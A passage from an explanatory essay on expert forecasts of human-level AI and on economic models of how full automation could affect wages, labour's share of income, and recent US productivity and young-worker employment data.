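| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every task | 2042 |
| The same survey | Every occupation | 2098 |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | Nearly all non-physical work, better than 90% of professionals, at up to five times the cost | 2050, if it happens by 2100 |
| Skilled forecasters, same survey | The same | 2047, if it happens by 2100 |
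| 103 AI researchers, October 2026 | A wide range of intellectual tasks, as well as a well-trained person | 47% said it exists or is at most two years away |

The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. The next one, described in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), analysed 1,580 responses and was not published until September 2026, when the answers were well over a year old. About 10% of the people invited had replied, and staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

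An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet researchers put the date for all occupations 56 years after the date for all tasks, and Grace and colleagues could not explain a similar gap in the earlier surveys. One possible explanation is that people imagine harder work when they have just been asked about surgeons and truck drivers than when they are asked about "tasks".

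Another difference in wording had a smaller but still large effect. Some respondents named the year when there would be a 50% chance of machines that can do every task, and their answers put such machines 17 years away. Others gave the chance for years that the survey had chosen, and their answers implied 34 years. Changing the question can therefore shift the answer far more than the five years the main estimate moved between 2023 and 2024.

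The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when most panel members would agree that such AI exists. The panel's 2050 date assumes that this happens before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Combining the two medians gives about a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

The loosest definition produced by far the earliest answers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% of the 103 researchers thought artificial general intelligence already existed, although 52% thought it would require a fundamental breakthrough. Only 19% considered current methods sufficient, so some respondents must have held both views or read the questions differently. The sample is also small.

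Experts' dates have also moved a long way. Researchers' median date for AI that can do "every task" was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, then moved 18 years earlier over the next two surveys. In 2019, just before language models took off, *Forecasting AI Progress* resurveyed people who had answered in 2016 and found that their combined estimate had moved later, from 2062 to 2076.

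Experts' forecasts for specific milestones have been too slow mainly for work that a computer can check. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Claude, guided by Alpöge, proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in three years. In spring 2026, the panel's experts and skilled forecasters expected the best 80% time horizon to reach about three and a half hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a result of just over three hours.

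Economists seem to disagree less about the technology than about its effects. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 leading economists, along with AI specialists, skilled forecasters and the public, and asked each group to consider slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. According to Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, the groups roughly agreed on the odds of each scenario, though AI specialists were somewhat more inclined to expect rapid progress. Even in the rapid scenario, only the AI specialists expected economic growth above 4% a year.

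### The forecasts people remember

Famous forecasts are a poor sample of all forecasts. If 1,000 people each guess at random among 20 possible dates, about 50 will be right by luck but look skilled. A little-known blogger, jamesoofou (2025), predicted that by mid-2026 AI would do programming tasks that take skilled people 64 hours. METR's figures suggest this was too fast, but if it had come true, people would now cite it as proof of foresight.

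Extreme forecasts also attract more attention than moderate ones, whether they predict superintelligence next year or a halt in progress. Cotra's list of ten forecasts is more informative because it appeared in advance, gave odds and included the ones that failed. Sceptics can do the same. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027, though METR's study has already made that look shaky.

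### When extending a trend makes sense

Extending a trend works best when the trend has lasted much longer than the period being forecast and its causes are likely to continue. Cotra's January forecast met both conditions. It looked one year ahead on a trend that had lasted since 2019. The faster pace since 2024 has a much shorter record, too short to justify extending it by ten years.

Knowing what caused the recent gains can raise or lower a forecaster's confidence. If the gains came mostly from compute, they should slow as chips and power run short. A one-time boost from reinforcement learning would also fade, but AI that speeds up its own development could make the curve steeper. Forecasters who agree on the data in METR's chart can therefore reasonably make different predictions.

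Forecasts also rely on the measure keeping its meaning. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* suggests that AI may improve more slowly at some kinds of work, such as negotiation, than at others, such as programming, just as wind turbines have become cheaper more slowly than transistors. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that nobody knows what time horizon would let a company do without its programmers, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate an estimate of how much AI speeds up programmers.

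Cotra suggests that AI could handle year-long projects well before its measured horizon reaches a year. A one-hour bug fix is hard to split among several people, but a year-long software project is mostly a collection of shorter jobs. If AI could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some AI agents might act as managers and divide bigger projects among others. Cotra doubts this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

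Predicting benchmark scores accurately doesn't show who is right about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected it by 2030 predicted the year's results about as well as people who expected it later. Some in the later group expect the same scores but think the scores are weaker evidence of how well AI can do real work.

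### Combining three futures

A simple way to handle this uncertainty is to describe a few possible futures, weight each one, and estimate the chance of reaching a milestone in each. The milestone here is a 50% time horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year, by November 2028, starting from 27 hours. The weights and chances are only illustrations.

| Future | Doubling time | Horizon in November 2028 | Weight | Chance of 2,000 hours |
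|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 3.6 months | About 2,700 hours | 50% | 65% |
| Slowdown | 7 months | About 290 hours | 30% | 5% |
| Acceleration | 2.5 months | About 21,000 hours | 20% | 95% |

The chances aren't 0% or 100% because growth could vary within each future and METR's measurements are noisy. Multiplying each chance by its weight and adding the results gives 53%. Averaging the horizons instead would be a mistake, because the acceleration future raises the average to about 5,600 hours, even though 80% of the weight is on futures that end far below that.

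The estimate falls from 53% to 35% with a 55% chance of a slowdown and a 10% chance of acceleration, and rises to 65% with a 20% chance of a slowdown and a 40% chance of acceleration.

New evidence should change the weights. By May 2027, the horizon would be about 86 hours if the trend continues, 49 in a slowdown and 142 with acceleration. Suppose METR reports about 50 hours, and the chance of such a result is 60% in a slowdown, 15% if the trend continues and 5% with acceleration. Multiplying each chance by that scenario's old weight, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%, raises the slowdown's weight from 30% to 68%. The forecast then falls from 53% to about 25%, even with the chances in the table unchanged.

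The chance of reaching human-level AI through this milestone also depends on how likely a system with a 2,000-hour horizon on checkable tasks is to match skilled people at nearly all non-physical work. Among people who accept every number in the table, someone who puts that likelihood at 30% would give such AI a 16% chance of arriving by November 2028 through this route, while someone who puts it at 80% would give it a 42% chance.

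## If AI could do every job, what would happen to wages?

If AI and robots together could do every paid job, including physical work, wages wouldn't necessarily fall to zero. A person who is worse than a machine at everything can still be worth hiring, because a machine busy with one job can't do another at the same time. How much that person would earn is much less certain.

Suppose an hour of AI computing produces either 100 reports or 10 schedules, and an hour of human work produces either one report or one schedule. The AI is better at both, but making a schedule takes it as long as writing 10 reports, while a person can make a schedule in the time it takes to write one report. People therefore have a comparative advantage in schedules, and the economy produces more if they make schedules and leave the reports to AI.

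If computing costs $1 an hour, a machine can make a schedule for 10 cents, so nobody would pay a person more than 10 cents an hour to do it. The person would refuse less than one cent an hour, because they could write a report worth that much instead. If computing costs $500 an hour, the wage would fall between $5 and $50. For a person to earn $20 an hour, computing would have to cost at least $200 an hour. Comparative advantage guarantees that people have something useful to do, but Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* points out that their wages could still be too low to buy food.

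### The price of computing

Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion that the opportunity cost of computing will stay high, because it depends on the most valuable thing anyone can do with it. In his example, the same computing could provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth only $200. The human still gets the patient, because using the AI as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering work for a $1,000 appointment.

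This works only while computing is scarce. Suppose computing becomes so plentiful that the price of the same amount falls from $2,000 to $900. An AI appointment now leaves the patient $100 better off, so the human doctor can charge at most $100. If the price falls to $800, the human doctor can't charge anything. A worker who is only slower than a machine can always accept lower pay, but a worker whose results are worse may find no buyers at any price, because a patient can't replace one good diagnosis with five mediocre ones.

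Smith answers that abundance creates its own demand. More AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants more from AI, so it gives up more and more by diverting AI to less valuable uses. He also notes that the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years, which suggests that computing power has bottlenecks. But he says that good jobs for people are possible, not guaranteed, and that they depend on limits that apply to AI but not to people, such as the supply of chips. Energy isn't such a limit, because people need it too.

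### Restrepo's model

Restrepo works out what happens when computing power keeps growing. In his model, people and computers can both do any task:

work done = human hours + computing power ÷ α

Here α is the computing power needed to match one person at that task. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every task, which is his definition of AGI, and that total computing power grows without limit. For physical work, "computing power" includes the energy that machines need.

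He then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential for growth. If its amount stays fixed while everything else expands, either growth stops or the work becomes immensely valuable. Producing energy, moving goods and advancing science are probably examples. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality or design, is useful, but the economy can keep growing without more of it.

AI eventually does at least part of all bottleneck work. If only people repaired power lines while AI expanded everything else a hundredfold, repairs would become so valuable that someone would use AI for them. This is compatible with comparative advantage, although that principle may seem to imply that people and machines should each specialise. When a very large country trades two goods with a tiny one, the tiny country can't supply all the large one needs of either, so the large country makes both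 and its costs set their prices. Similarly, AI would write all the reports and make most of the schedules. If computing cost $1 an hour, a person who made schedules a tenth as fast as AI would earn exactly 10 cents an hour.

Once AI can do all the bottleneck work, output depends on a simple sum. If all work is bottleneck work,

output = A × (computing power + the computing power it would take to replace all the workers)

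where *A* is the value that one unit of computing power produces. Each worker earns *A* times the computing power needed to replace them. Suppose *A* is $1 an hour, each of 100 workers would take 20 units to replace, and the economy has 1,000 units. Output is $3,000 an hour, and the workers receive $2,000 of it, or 67%. When computing power reaches 18,000 units, output is $20,000 and the workers' share is 10%. At 198,000 units it is 1%. Each worker earns $20 an hour throughout.

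Restrepo's figures for brains and computers also give a rough estimate of how long the labour share would take to fall. They imply that eight billion brains have between 80,000 and 8 million times the computing power of all the world's computers. If AI needed as many operations as a brain, the labour share could stay above 50% until computers matched the brains' total computing power. That would take 12 to 17 years if computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, as AI chip sales have recently. If AI needed only a thousandth as many operations as a brain, it would take five to ten years. So even if the labour share tends to zero in the long run, it could still be large a decade after AI learned to do every job.

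People may keep some supplementary work permanently, but only because so many of them are available for it that their wages are below the cost of the computing that would replace them. If their wages rose to that cost, AI would take over the work.

Restrepo's basic model leaves out further technological progress. When he lets AI do scientific research, technology improves as computing power grows, and every worker's output becomes more valuable. Suppose computing power grows 20% a year and, because ideas get harder to find, technology improves only half as fast. Output then grows about 30% a year and wages about 10%. Labour's share of income still tends to zero, even though wages keep rising.

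### Does his guarantee hold?

To prove that AGI would not lower average wages, Restrepo imagines moving a representative 1% of workers to a zone without AI, where they work as people did before AI. They would produce as much as they used to. If they had been earning less than that in the AI economy, moving them would increase total output. But competitive markets already maximize output, so no such gain is possible, and the workers' total pay in the AI economy must be at least what it was before AI.

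The proof fails if land or energy is scarce, because the workers in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it. Restrepo thinks this could reduce wages only to a limited extent, since AI would also help people produce more energy and use land better.

The guarantee covers workers as a group, so some of them can still lose heavily. If a shortage of chips holds AI back during the transition, AI takes over tasks gradually and wages adjust smoothly. But wages can drop suddenly if the constraint is a lack of clever methods. Suppose the only people who can do an essential task earn $300 an hour, and a new program can do an hour of their work with $40 worth of computing. Their pay falls to $40 an hour as soon as the program is released.

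The economists Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in their *Discussion* of Restrepo's paper, consider the benefit to workers "much less assured". Their main objection is that Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no computers, whereas the world has already automated a great deal. Going from no automation to full automation could raise wages overall even if the automation still to come lowers them.

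They also doubt that workers would still be paid the value of what they add. The owners of AI could become rich enough to dominate politics and then change the rules by which people are paid. Restrepo's proof relies on competitive markets, so it doesn't cover this possibility. People also spend their money differently as they get richer, for example more on healthcare and entertainment, but Restrepo assumes that they don't.

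Thompson and colleagues also question whether computing power will grow fast enough for the long run to matter. The performance of ordinary processors per dollar improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. AI chips have since improved by about 49% a year. But if progress does slow, firms may keep employing people long after AI becomes able to replace them, because AI would cost too much. The price of computing would then protect wages, as in the example of the schedules, but only while it stayed high.

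### Two thresholds

Much of the disagreement over wages is about how easily AI can replace people, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 2, firms use about 2% more AI relative to labour when AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour. An elasticity of zero means the two work only in fixed proportions, like a lorry and its driver, while an infinite elasticity means they are interchangeable.

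Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, derives what happens when an economy gets slightly more AI while the hours people work and its other capital, such as buildings and vehicles, stay the same. For each 1% increase in AI:

change in output = (1 − α) × s

change in labour share = −(1 − 1/σ) × s

change in wage = the sum of the two

Here α (a different quantity from Restrepo's) is the share of income that goes to other capital, σ is the elasticity, and *s* is AI's share of the income that AI and labour receive together. More AI reduces labour's share of income if σ is above 1, but it reduces the wage only if σ is above 1/α, because below that level output grows faster than labour's share shrinks. If other capital receives a third of all income, 1/α is 3. The table shows the effect of 10% more AI when *s* is 20%.

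| Elasticity | Output | Labour share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.3% | +2.0% | +3.3% |
| 1 | +1.3% | No change | +1.3% |
| 2 | +1.3% | −1.0% | +0.3% |
| 3 | +1.3% | −1.3% | No change |
| 10 | +1.3% | −1.8% | −0.5% |
| Infinite | +1.3% | −2.0% | −0.7% |

If the elasticity is between 1 and 3, workers earn more but receive a smaller share of what the economy produces. Yango uses an elasticity of 2 and considers anything above 3 implausible, since most estimates of how easily capital replaces labour are between 0.4 and 0.7, and the high ones reach only about 1.3. But those estimates come from machines that could each do only a few things. They are a reasonable guide to the next few years, when AI will still need people for much of the work. An AI that can do every job as well as a person is by definition close to a perfect substitute, so the bottom rows of the table apply.

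Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, treat the change from AI as a tool to AI as a replacement for human thinking as the defining feature of transformative AI. While AI is a tool, more of it makes human thinking more valuable. Once AI can do all essential tasks, the scarce input is the hardware it runs on, and the share of income going to owners of computers and robots rises towards 100%.

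The falls in the table are small because the increase in AI is small. Suppose that AI workers are perfect substitutes for people and increase the total amount of labour a thousandfold, while the number of buildings, roads and machines stays the same. With a capital share of one third, the wage falls by 90%. If other capital also grows a thousandfold, the wage returns to where it started. Pay therefore depends partly on how quickly AI labour grows compared with other capital. Epoch AI fears that AI labour would grow faster at first, since the world's computing power doubles every few years but doubling the American railway network would be a huge task. AI workers could also help to build railways, though, which would shorten the period of low wages.

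### Land, energy and horses

Wages could fall because AI can multiply labour and capital but not land. Suppose labour receives 60% of income, capital 30% and land 10%. If AI increases both labour and capital a thousandfold, the wage halves. If it increases them a millionfold, the wage falls to a quarter of its original level. These losses are modest relative to the growth, and technology that doubled productivity would offset the first. But the calculation assumes that land keeps its 10% share. If other inputs can't easily replace land, landowners' share rises as everything else becomes plentiful, and wages fall further.

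Epoch AI argues that technology can't make up for scarcity forever. If productivity grew just 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. At some point improvement has to slow down, and from then on every additional machine lowers the value of labour. Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth kept wages near subsistence in much the same way, but there was a floor, because when people couldn't afford food, the population shrank and wages recovered. Machines would remove that floor. If a machine can do a day's work for $2 of electricity and wear, competition can push the daily wage down to $2, even if a person can't live on it.

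The essay gives a one in three chance that wages fall below subsistence by 2045 and a two in three chance that they do by 2125. These are personal guesses, and the physical argument supports them only weakly, because limits that matter in 30,000 years are little help in predicting the next 20. Wages would collapse by 2045 only if AI workers multiplied much faster than factories, power stations and other capital.

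Wages can also lose value because prices rise. Someone who earns $3,000 a month and spends $1,000 on food, fuel and rent could no longer afford them if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy until the same things cost $4,000. Smith considers this the real danger and explains it in Noahpinion using the example of horses. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but that didn't save them when motor vehicles arrived. Although feed was getting cheaper, stables took up expensive city land and horses needed people to look after them. The land and labor were worth more in other uses, so owners got rid of their horses.

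The comparison with horses fails in several places. Owners decided how many horses to keep, while people decide for themselves whether to have children. Horses also couldn't own land, buy anything or vote to limit cars. Smith expects that governments would restrict or tax AI's energy use long before people starved, and he favours laws to keep data centres from taking too much land and power. Horses couldn't learn a new trade either, whereas people who lost farm work moved into factories and offices.

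But most of these differences protect people's lives and incomes, not their wages. A vote can secure a pension or a cheap electricity tariff, but it doesn't make an hour of work more valuable to an employer. Learning a new trade can, but only if machines can't learn it just as fast, and the assumption here is that they always can. So, as with horses, the market value of someone's work can fall below the cost of keeping them alive. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that people still keep horses, mostly for fun, but far fewer than before the car. Similarly, some people might find well-paid work as entertainers or companions, but there might not be enough of these jobs for everyone.

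### The last task

So far AI has been able to do everything. If even one essential task is beyond it, the result can be completely different.

Suppose treating a patient takes ten tasks of one hour each, and clinics can sell a treatment for $1,000. A person who does all ten tasks can earn up to $100 an hour. AI then takes over nine of them at a cost of $1 each. The person now needs only one hour per patient, and that hour is worth up to $991. Once AI can also do the tenth task for $1, a clinic would pay a person at most $1 for it.

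The increase to $991 depends on demand. Suppose 100 workers could treat 10 patients an hour before and 100 after. If only 30 patients an hour want treatment, clinics need only 30 workers, and competition from the other 70 pushes the wage down. Workers who can do the tasks that still need people earn more only if they stay scarce.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, extend this to a whole economy. They rank all tasks by how much computing it takes to automate them, and suppose that machines take over the easiest first. Different tasks can't easily replace one another, so output depends heavily on the scarcest. If the elasticity between tasks is 0.5, their formula for output becomes

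output = A ÷ (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L)

where *Φ* is the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* is the supply of machines, *L* is the supply of labour and *A* is the level of technology. The formula holds until people are so plentiful in the remaining tasks that some of them go back to working alongside machines. With ten times as many machines as workers, and *A* and *L* set to 1, it gives these results:

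| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| All | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

At first automation helps workers a great deal, because plentiful machines do more of the tasks and people can concentrate on the rest. Once machines can do about 70% of tasks, wages fall because too many people are competing for the remaining work. Most of this fall happens while at least a tenth of the tasks still require people. In one of Korinek and Suh's own examples, in which tasks are even harder to substitute for one another, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks and then drop by about 85%. Rising wages are therefore poor evidence that automation will keep helping workers.

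The table also shows that the wage collapse in this model is consistent with Restrepo's guarantee. The wage under full automation is exactly what it was with no automation, as his proof allows, but far below its peak. The comparison with no automation is irrelevant to a worker today. Korinek and Suh choose their starting values to resemble a modern economy, with machines doing 61% of tasks and workers receiving 66% of income. By their formula, the wage falls 64%, from 1.40 at the start to 0.50 under full automation. So Thompson and colleagues' doubt about the starting point is justified, at least in this model.

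Better technology could reverse the fall in wages, since raising *A* raises the wage. To bring the wage back to 1.40, *A* would have to rise 2.8-fold, which takes about 21 years at 5% a year and 11 years at 10%. Korinek and Suh find that if machines also automate research, wages can eventually rise faster than ever. But they also find that if production depends on a fixed resource, such as minerals, that receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even when automation is slow. They don't model the two together, so their paper doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

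### A race with investment

In the table the supply of machines is fixed, but automation makes investment more profitable, and a larger stock of machines makes the remaining human work more valuable. Wages then depend on which grows faster. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases:

| Scenario | What machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks more each year | Rise about 2% a year |
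| Baseline AGI | Everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some hard ones remain | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

If some tasks always remain unautomated, faster automation is good for wages up to a point. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, wages grow fastest when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Above 18% a year, investment can't keep up and wages collapse. The exact percentages are unreliable because the model's economy can grow 18% a year, far faster than any real one. But the order of events still matters, because in the burst scenario labour regains its value only after years of low wages, which is too long for a household with a mortgage to wait.

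Whether some tasks will always remain for people depends partly on the limits of the brain. Korinek and Suh point out that a brain has limited computing power, so the tasks people can do may have a maximum difficulty that machines will eventually reach. They also question how much comfort to take from the fact that technology has always created new jobs. Writing prompts for AI was a new job, but it consists of deciding what to ask for, writing it down, reading the answer and judging it, all of which people did before. If new jobs only recombine old mental skills, a machine with those skills can do the new jobs from the first day.

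Some workers would also fare worse than others. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI and Policies to Mitigate AI's Impact on Inequality*, model an economy in which AI competes with some workers, such as routine programmers and translators, but not with others. As AI gets cheaper, the pay of workers it can replace falls, even if few of them are left. The pay of teachers and doctors grows in line with the economy, and the pay of engineers who build AI grows faster. The gains for these last two groups depend on AI never learning to do their work. AI already does a growing share of AI research, so the engineers may lose their advantage first.

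### Work that people want from people

Some work may stay human because buyers value it partly for being done by a person. Alex Imas calls this work the relational sector. In *What will be scarce?*, he expects workers to move there from jobs that AI automates, much as 40% of the American workforce once moved from farms to factories and offices. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expects this because the number of people stays limited however much machines produce.

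This sector wouldn't have to be large to support wages. Suppose average income is $50,000 a year, of which $30,000 comes from wages. If AI raises average income tenfold, people need to spend only 6% of it on human services to provide the same $30,000 per person. At 10%, wages would rise to $50,000, even though labour's share of income would have fallen from 60% to 10%. But if income only doubled, people would need to spend 30% of it to keep wages at $30,000. Demand for human services therefore protects wages much better if AI makes everyone rich than if it merely replaces people. That protection also depends on whether the people who receive the new income want that much human service.

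Some evidence suggests that demand for human services may not grow enough. In *A serious consideration of what a post AGI economy and labor market might look like*, Gijs reports an objection to Imas that people haven't spent much of their growing incomes on watching performers. Gijs replies that the relational sector is much broader, and includes chefs, tailors, coaches, bodyguards, drivers and even lawyers. This list seems too broad, because although diners may enjoy knowing that a chef cooked their meal, most people hire a driver to get somewhere and a lawyer to win a case. MIT FutureTech's copy of *What will be scarce?* has a better example, a coffee business that is removing automation and hiring more baristas per shop because customers like the hospitality. But these customers are comparing baristas with today's machines, not with machines that are equally charming.

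Restrepo thinks that enough computing power can make up for the lack of a human touch. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a tireless AI knew them perfectly and matched the best in the world, or would keep a sick child from a better doctor because it was a machine. These examples are persuasive because patients mainly want to get well. Thompson and colleagues argue that sport is different, because people watch athletes to see a human being struggle. A robot that runs 100 metres in five seconds wouldn't replace the Olympic final. Demand for human work is probably safest where people pay for the effort itself, but few people earn a living that way now.

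### Jobs reserved by law

A society can also decide that only people may do certain jobs. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give judges, priests and lawmakers as examples. If there are enough of them, wages can keep rising even after machines can do every job. In one simulation, a government starts limiting automation in year 14 of the baseline scenario, and wages keep growing exponentially instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but it eventually gives up almost all of the output that full automation would have allowed.

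Rules that reserve jobs for people may be hard to keep. If AI judges were clearly fairer than human ones, defendants would start demanding them. A country that reserves many jobs would also have higher costs than one that doesn't.

Requiring by law that a human do a job doesn't guarantee a good wage either. Suppose a human must approve every prescription, and each approval takes a minute. One person can approve 480 in an eight-hour day, so a country that issues 4.8 million prescriptions a day needs 10,000 approvers. If anyone may do the job, millions of people without other work could apply, and the pay would be low. If the law also requires a licence and few people can get one, approvers would earn a lot, but the rule would protect only those 10,000 people.

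## What do jobs, pay and output show so far?

Nobody can yet check models of a fully automated economy against events, but if AI had replaced a large share of workers since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, official statistics should show it. American output per hour is growing at about its usual rate. Workers' share of income is at a record low, but it had been falling for decades before ChatGPT. The most likely effect of AI so far is that companies are hiring fewer young people for the kinds of work AI can do.

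### Output per hour

Labour productivity is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. In American businesses outside farming, it rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is close to the average of 2.2% a year since 1947 and above the 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

The timing makes it doubtful that AI explains the improvement in productivity, which grew 2.0% in 2023, 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025. Growth peaked before AI agents could do much, then slowed while AI was improving fastest. Another explanation, from Indeed Hiring Lab, is that companies hired so many people in 2022 that output per hour fell, and it has been recovering since.

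These figures could still include a modest effect from AI. Suppose half of all workers use AI for a tenth of their hours, and it cuts the time needed for that work by 30%. That saves 1.5% of all hours, or half a percentage point a year if the change takes three years. Without that half point, growth over the past year would have been 1.6%, about the same as before the pandemic. A far more capable model adds little to these savings until people use it for more of their work.

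### Workers' share of income

Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. Gross domestic income is everything that people and companies earn from production in the country, about $33 trillion a year. The year 2026 is on track to be the first since 1929 in which employees receive less than half of it. A different measure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which covers only businesses outside farming and counts part of self-employed people's income as pay, stands at 53.0%, the lowest since 1947.

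Both measures were falling long before ChatGPT. The first peaked at about 58% in 1970. The second stayed near 63% until the early 2000s and then began a long decline, according to Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026). Economists have blamed cheaper computers, imports, weaker unions and the rise of a few very profitable companies. The New York Fed article finds that the fall since the pandemic looks much like those in earlier business cycles.

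Some of the decline may reflect how income is classified. A doctor who owns a clinic can take income as profit instead of salary, which often saves tax. The economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick attribute about a third of the fall in the corporate labour share since 2000 to such reclassification, according to econjared's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*.

Prices matter too, because

change in labour share ≈ growth in hourly pay − growth in output per hour − growth in the price of output

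Over the year to the third quarter, hourly pay and benefits rose 4.5% and output per hour rose 2.1%, so the labour share would fall if businesses' prices rose by more than 2.4%. New tariffs can raise prices that much even if machines replace no workers. Joel Prakken's *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (Haver Analytics, 2026) excludes tariffs and similar taxes, since neither workers nor owners receive that money. On this measure, the labour share fell from 69% in 2000 to 61% in 2022, but had not fallen further by early 2026.

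The decline over the past year is harder to dismiss. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) put employees' share of gross domestic income at 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025, so it has since fallen 1.8 points, compared with 6.6 points in the 45 years before. Revisions to the data in September may explain part of the drop. AI may also have contributed by raising its suppliers' profits. Information technology companies now earn about 30% of the profits of the S&P 500, up from less than 20% before the pandemic, and they employ relatively few people. But this effect would come from building AI, not from AI doing people's jobs, and it could reverse if competition reduced those profits.

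Hourly earnings in America rose only 3% in the year to November, less than inflation, and the economy lost 6,000 jobs that month, according to Common Dreams' *Just in Time for Holidays*. Because raises in services and in goods industries have diverged, Anna Wong of Bloomberg Economics suspects that companies' use of AI is holding pay down, but this is speculation so far. *Demography, Deportations and the Trump Stall*, by the economist Paul Krugman, offers a simpler explanation for slow job growth: older workers are retiring and fewer immigrants are arriving to replace them. In July, 80.4% of people aged 25 to 54 had jobs, only slightly below the 80.7% of early 2025. If AI were destroying jobs on a large scale, that figure should have fallen further.

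### Young workers in exposed occupations

National totals can hide large changes in small groups. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by how many of their tasks a language model could take on, and compares the groups by age.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore have 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no such gap. When the study first appeared in August 2025, its headline figure was 13%, but the economists have since changed their method. By the current method, the gap was 15% in July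 2025, so it has grown by four percentage points since then.

Companies opened this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by firing more of them. Basic salaries have hardly changed. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks outright, while employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it for help. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge taught in schools and written in manuals more easily than it replaces experience.

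Even if AI caused the entire gap, the missing jobs would be about 1% of all jobs in the sample. Workers aged 22 to 25 hold less than a tenth of those jobs, and just over half of these workers were in exposed occupations. Total employment at the same companies grew 6%. So people starting their careers could face a serious problem even while the overall labour market is stable.

### Could something else explain the gap?

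Iscenko and Curto Millet, two economists at Google, blame interest rates for weak entry-level hiring. The Federal Reserve raised rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, and newcomers usually suffer most when hiring slows, as Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) explains. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) also shows that job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release. An analysis of Swedish job adverts in ProMarket used the seven months between Sweden's first rate rise and ChatGPT's release to separate their effects, and found little evidence of an effect from ChatGPT.

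ChatGPT clearly didn't start the slowdown. But the gap in the ADP data kept growing after interest rates peaked and began to fall. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds a statistically significant effect only from 2024 onward with its fullest set of controls. That delay is more consistent with AI being the cause than an immediate effect would be, because the best models of early 2023 could reliably do only tasks that take a person a few minutes.

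Employers' earlier over-hiring explains another part of the decline. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic rise, but this reversal was complete by November 2022 and the decline continued. Leaving out technology companies or computer jobs makes little difference.

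In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) point to remote work instead. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The jobs most exposed to AI are often ones people can do from home, and companies may be less willing to train beginners remotely. Accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link with AI in their data, but not in ADP's.

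The table gives the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25, after Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for each rival explanation.

| Allowing for | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
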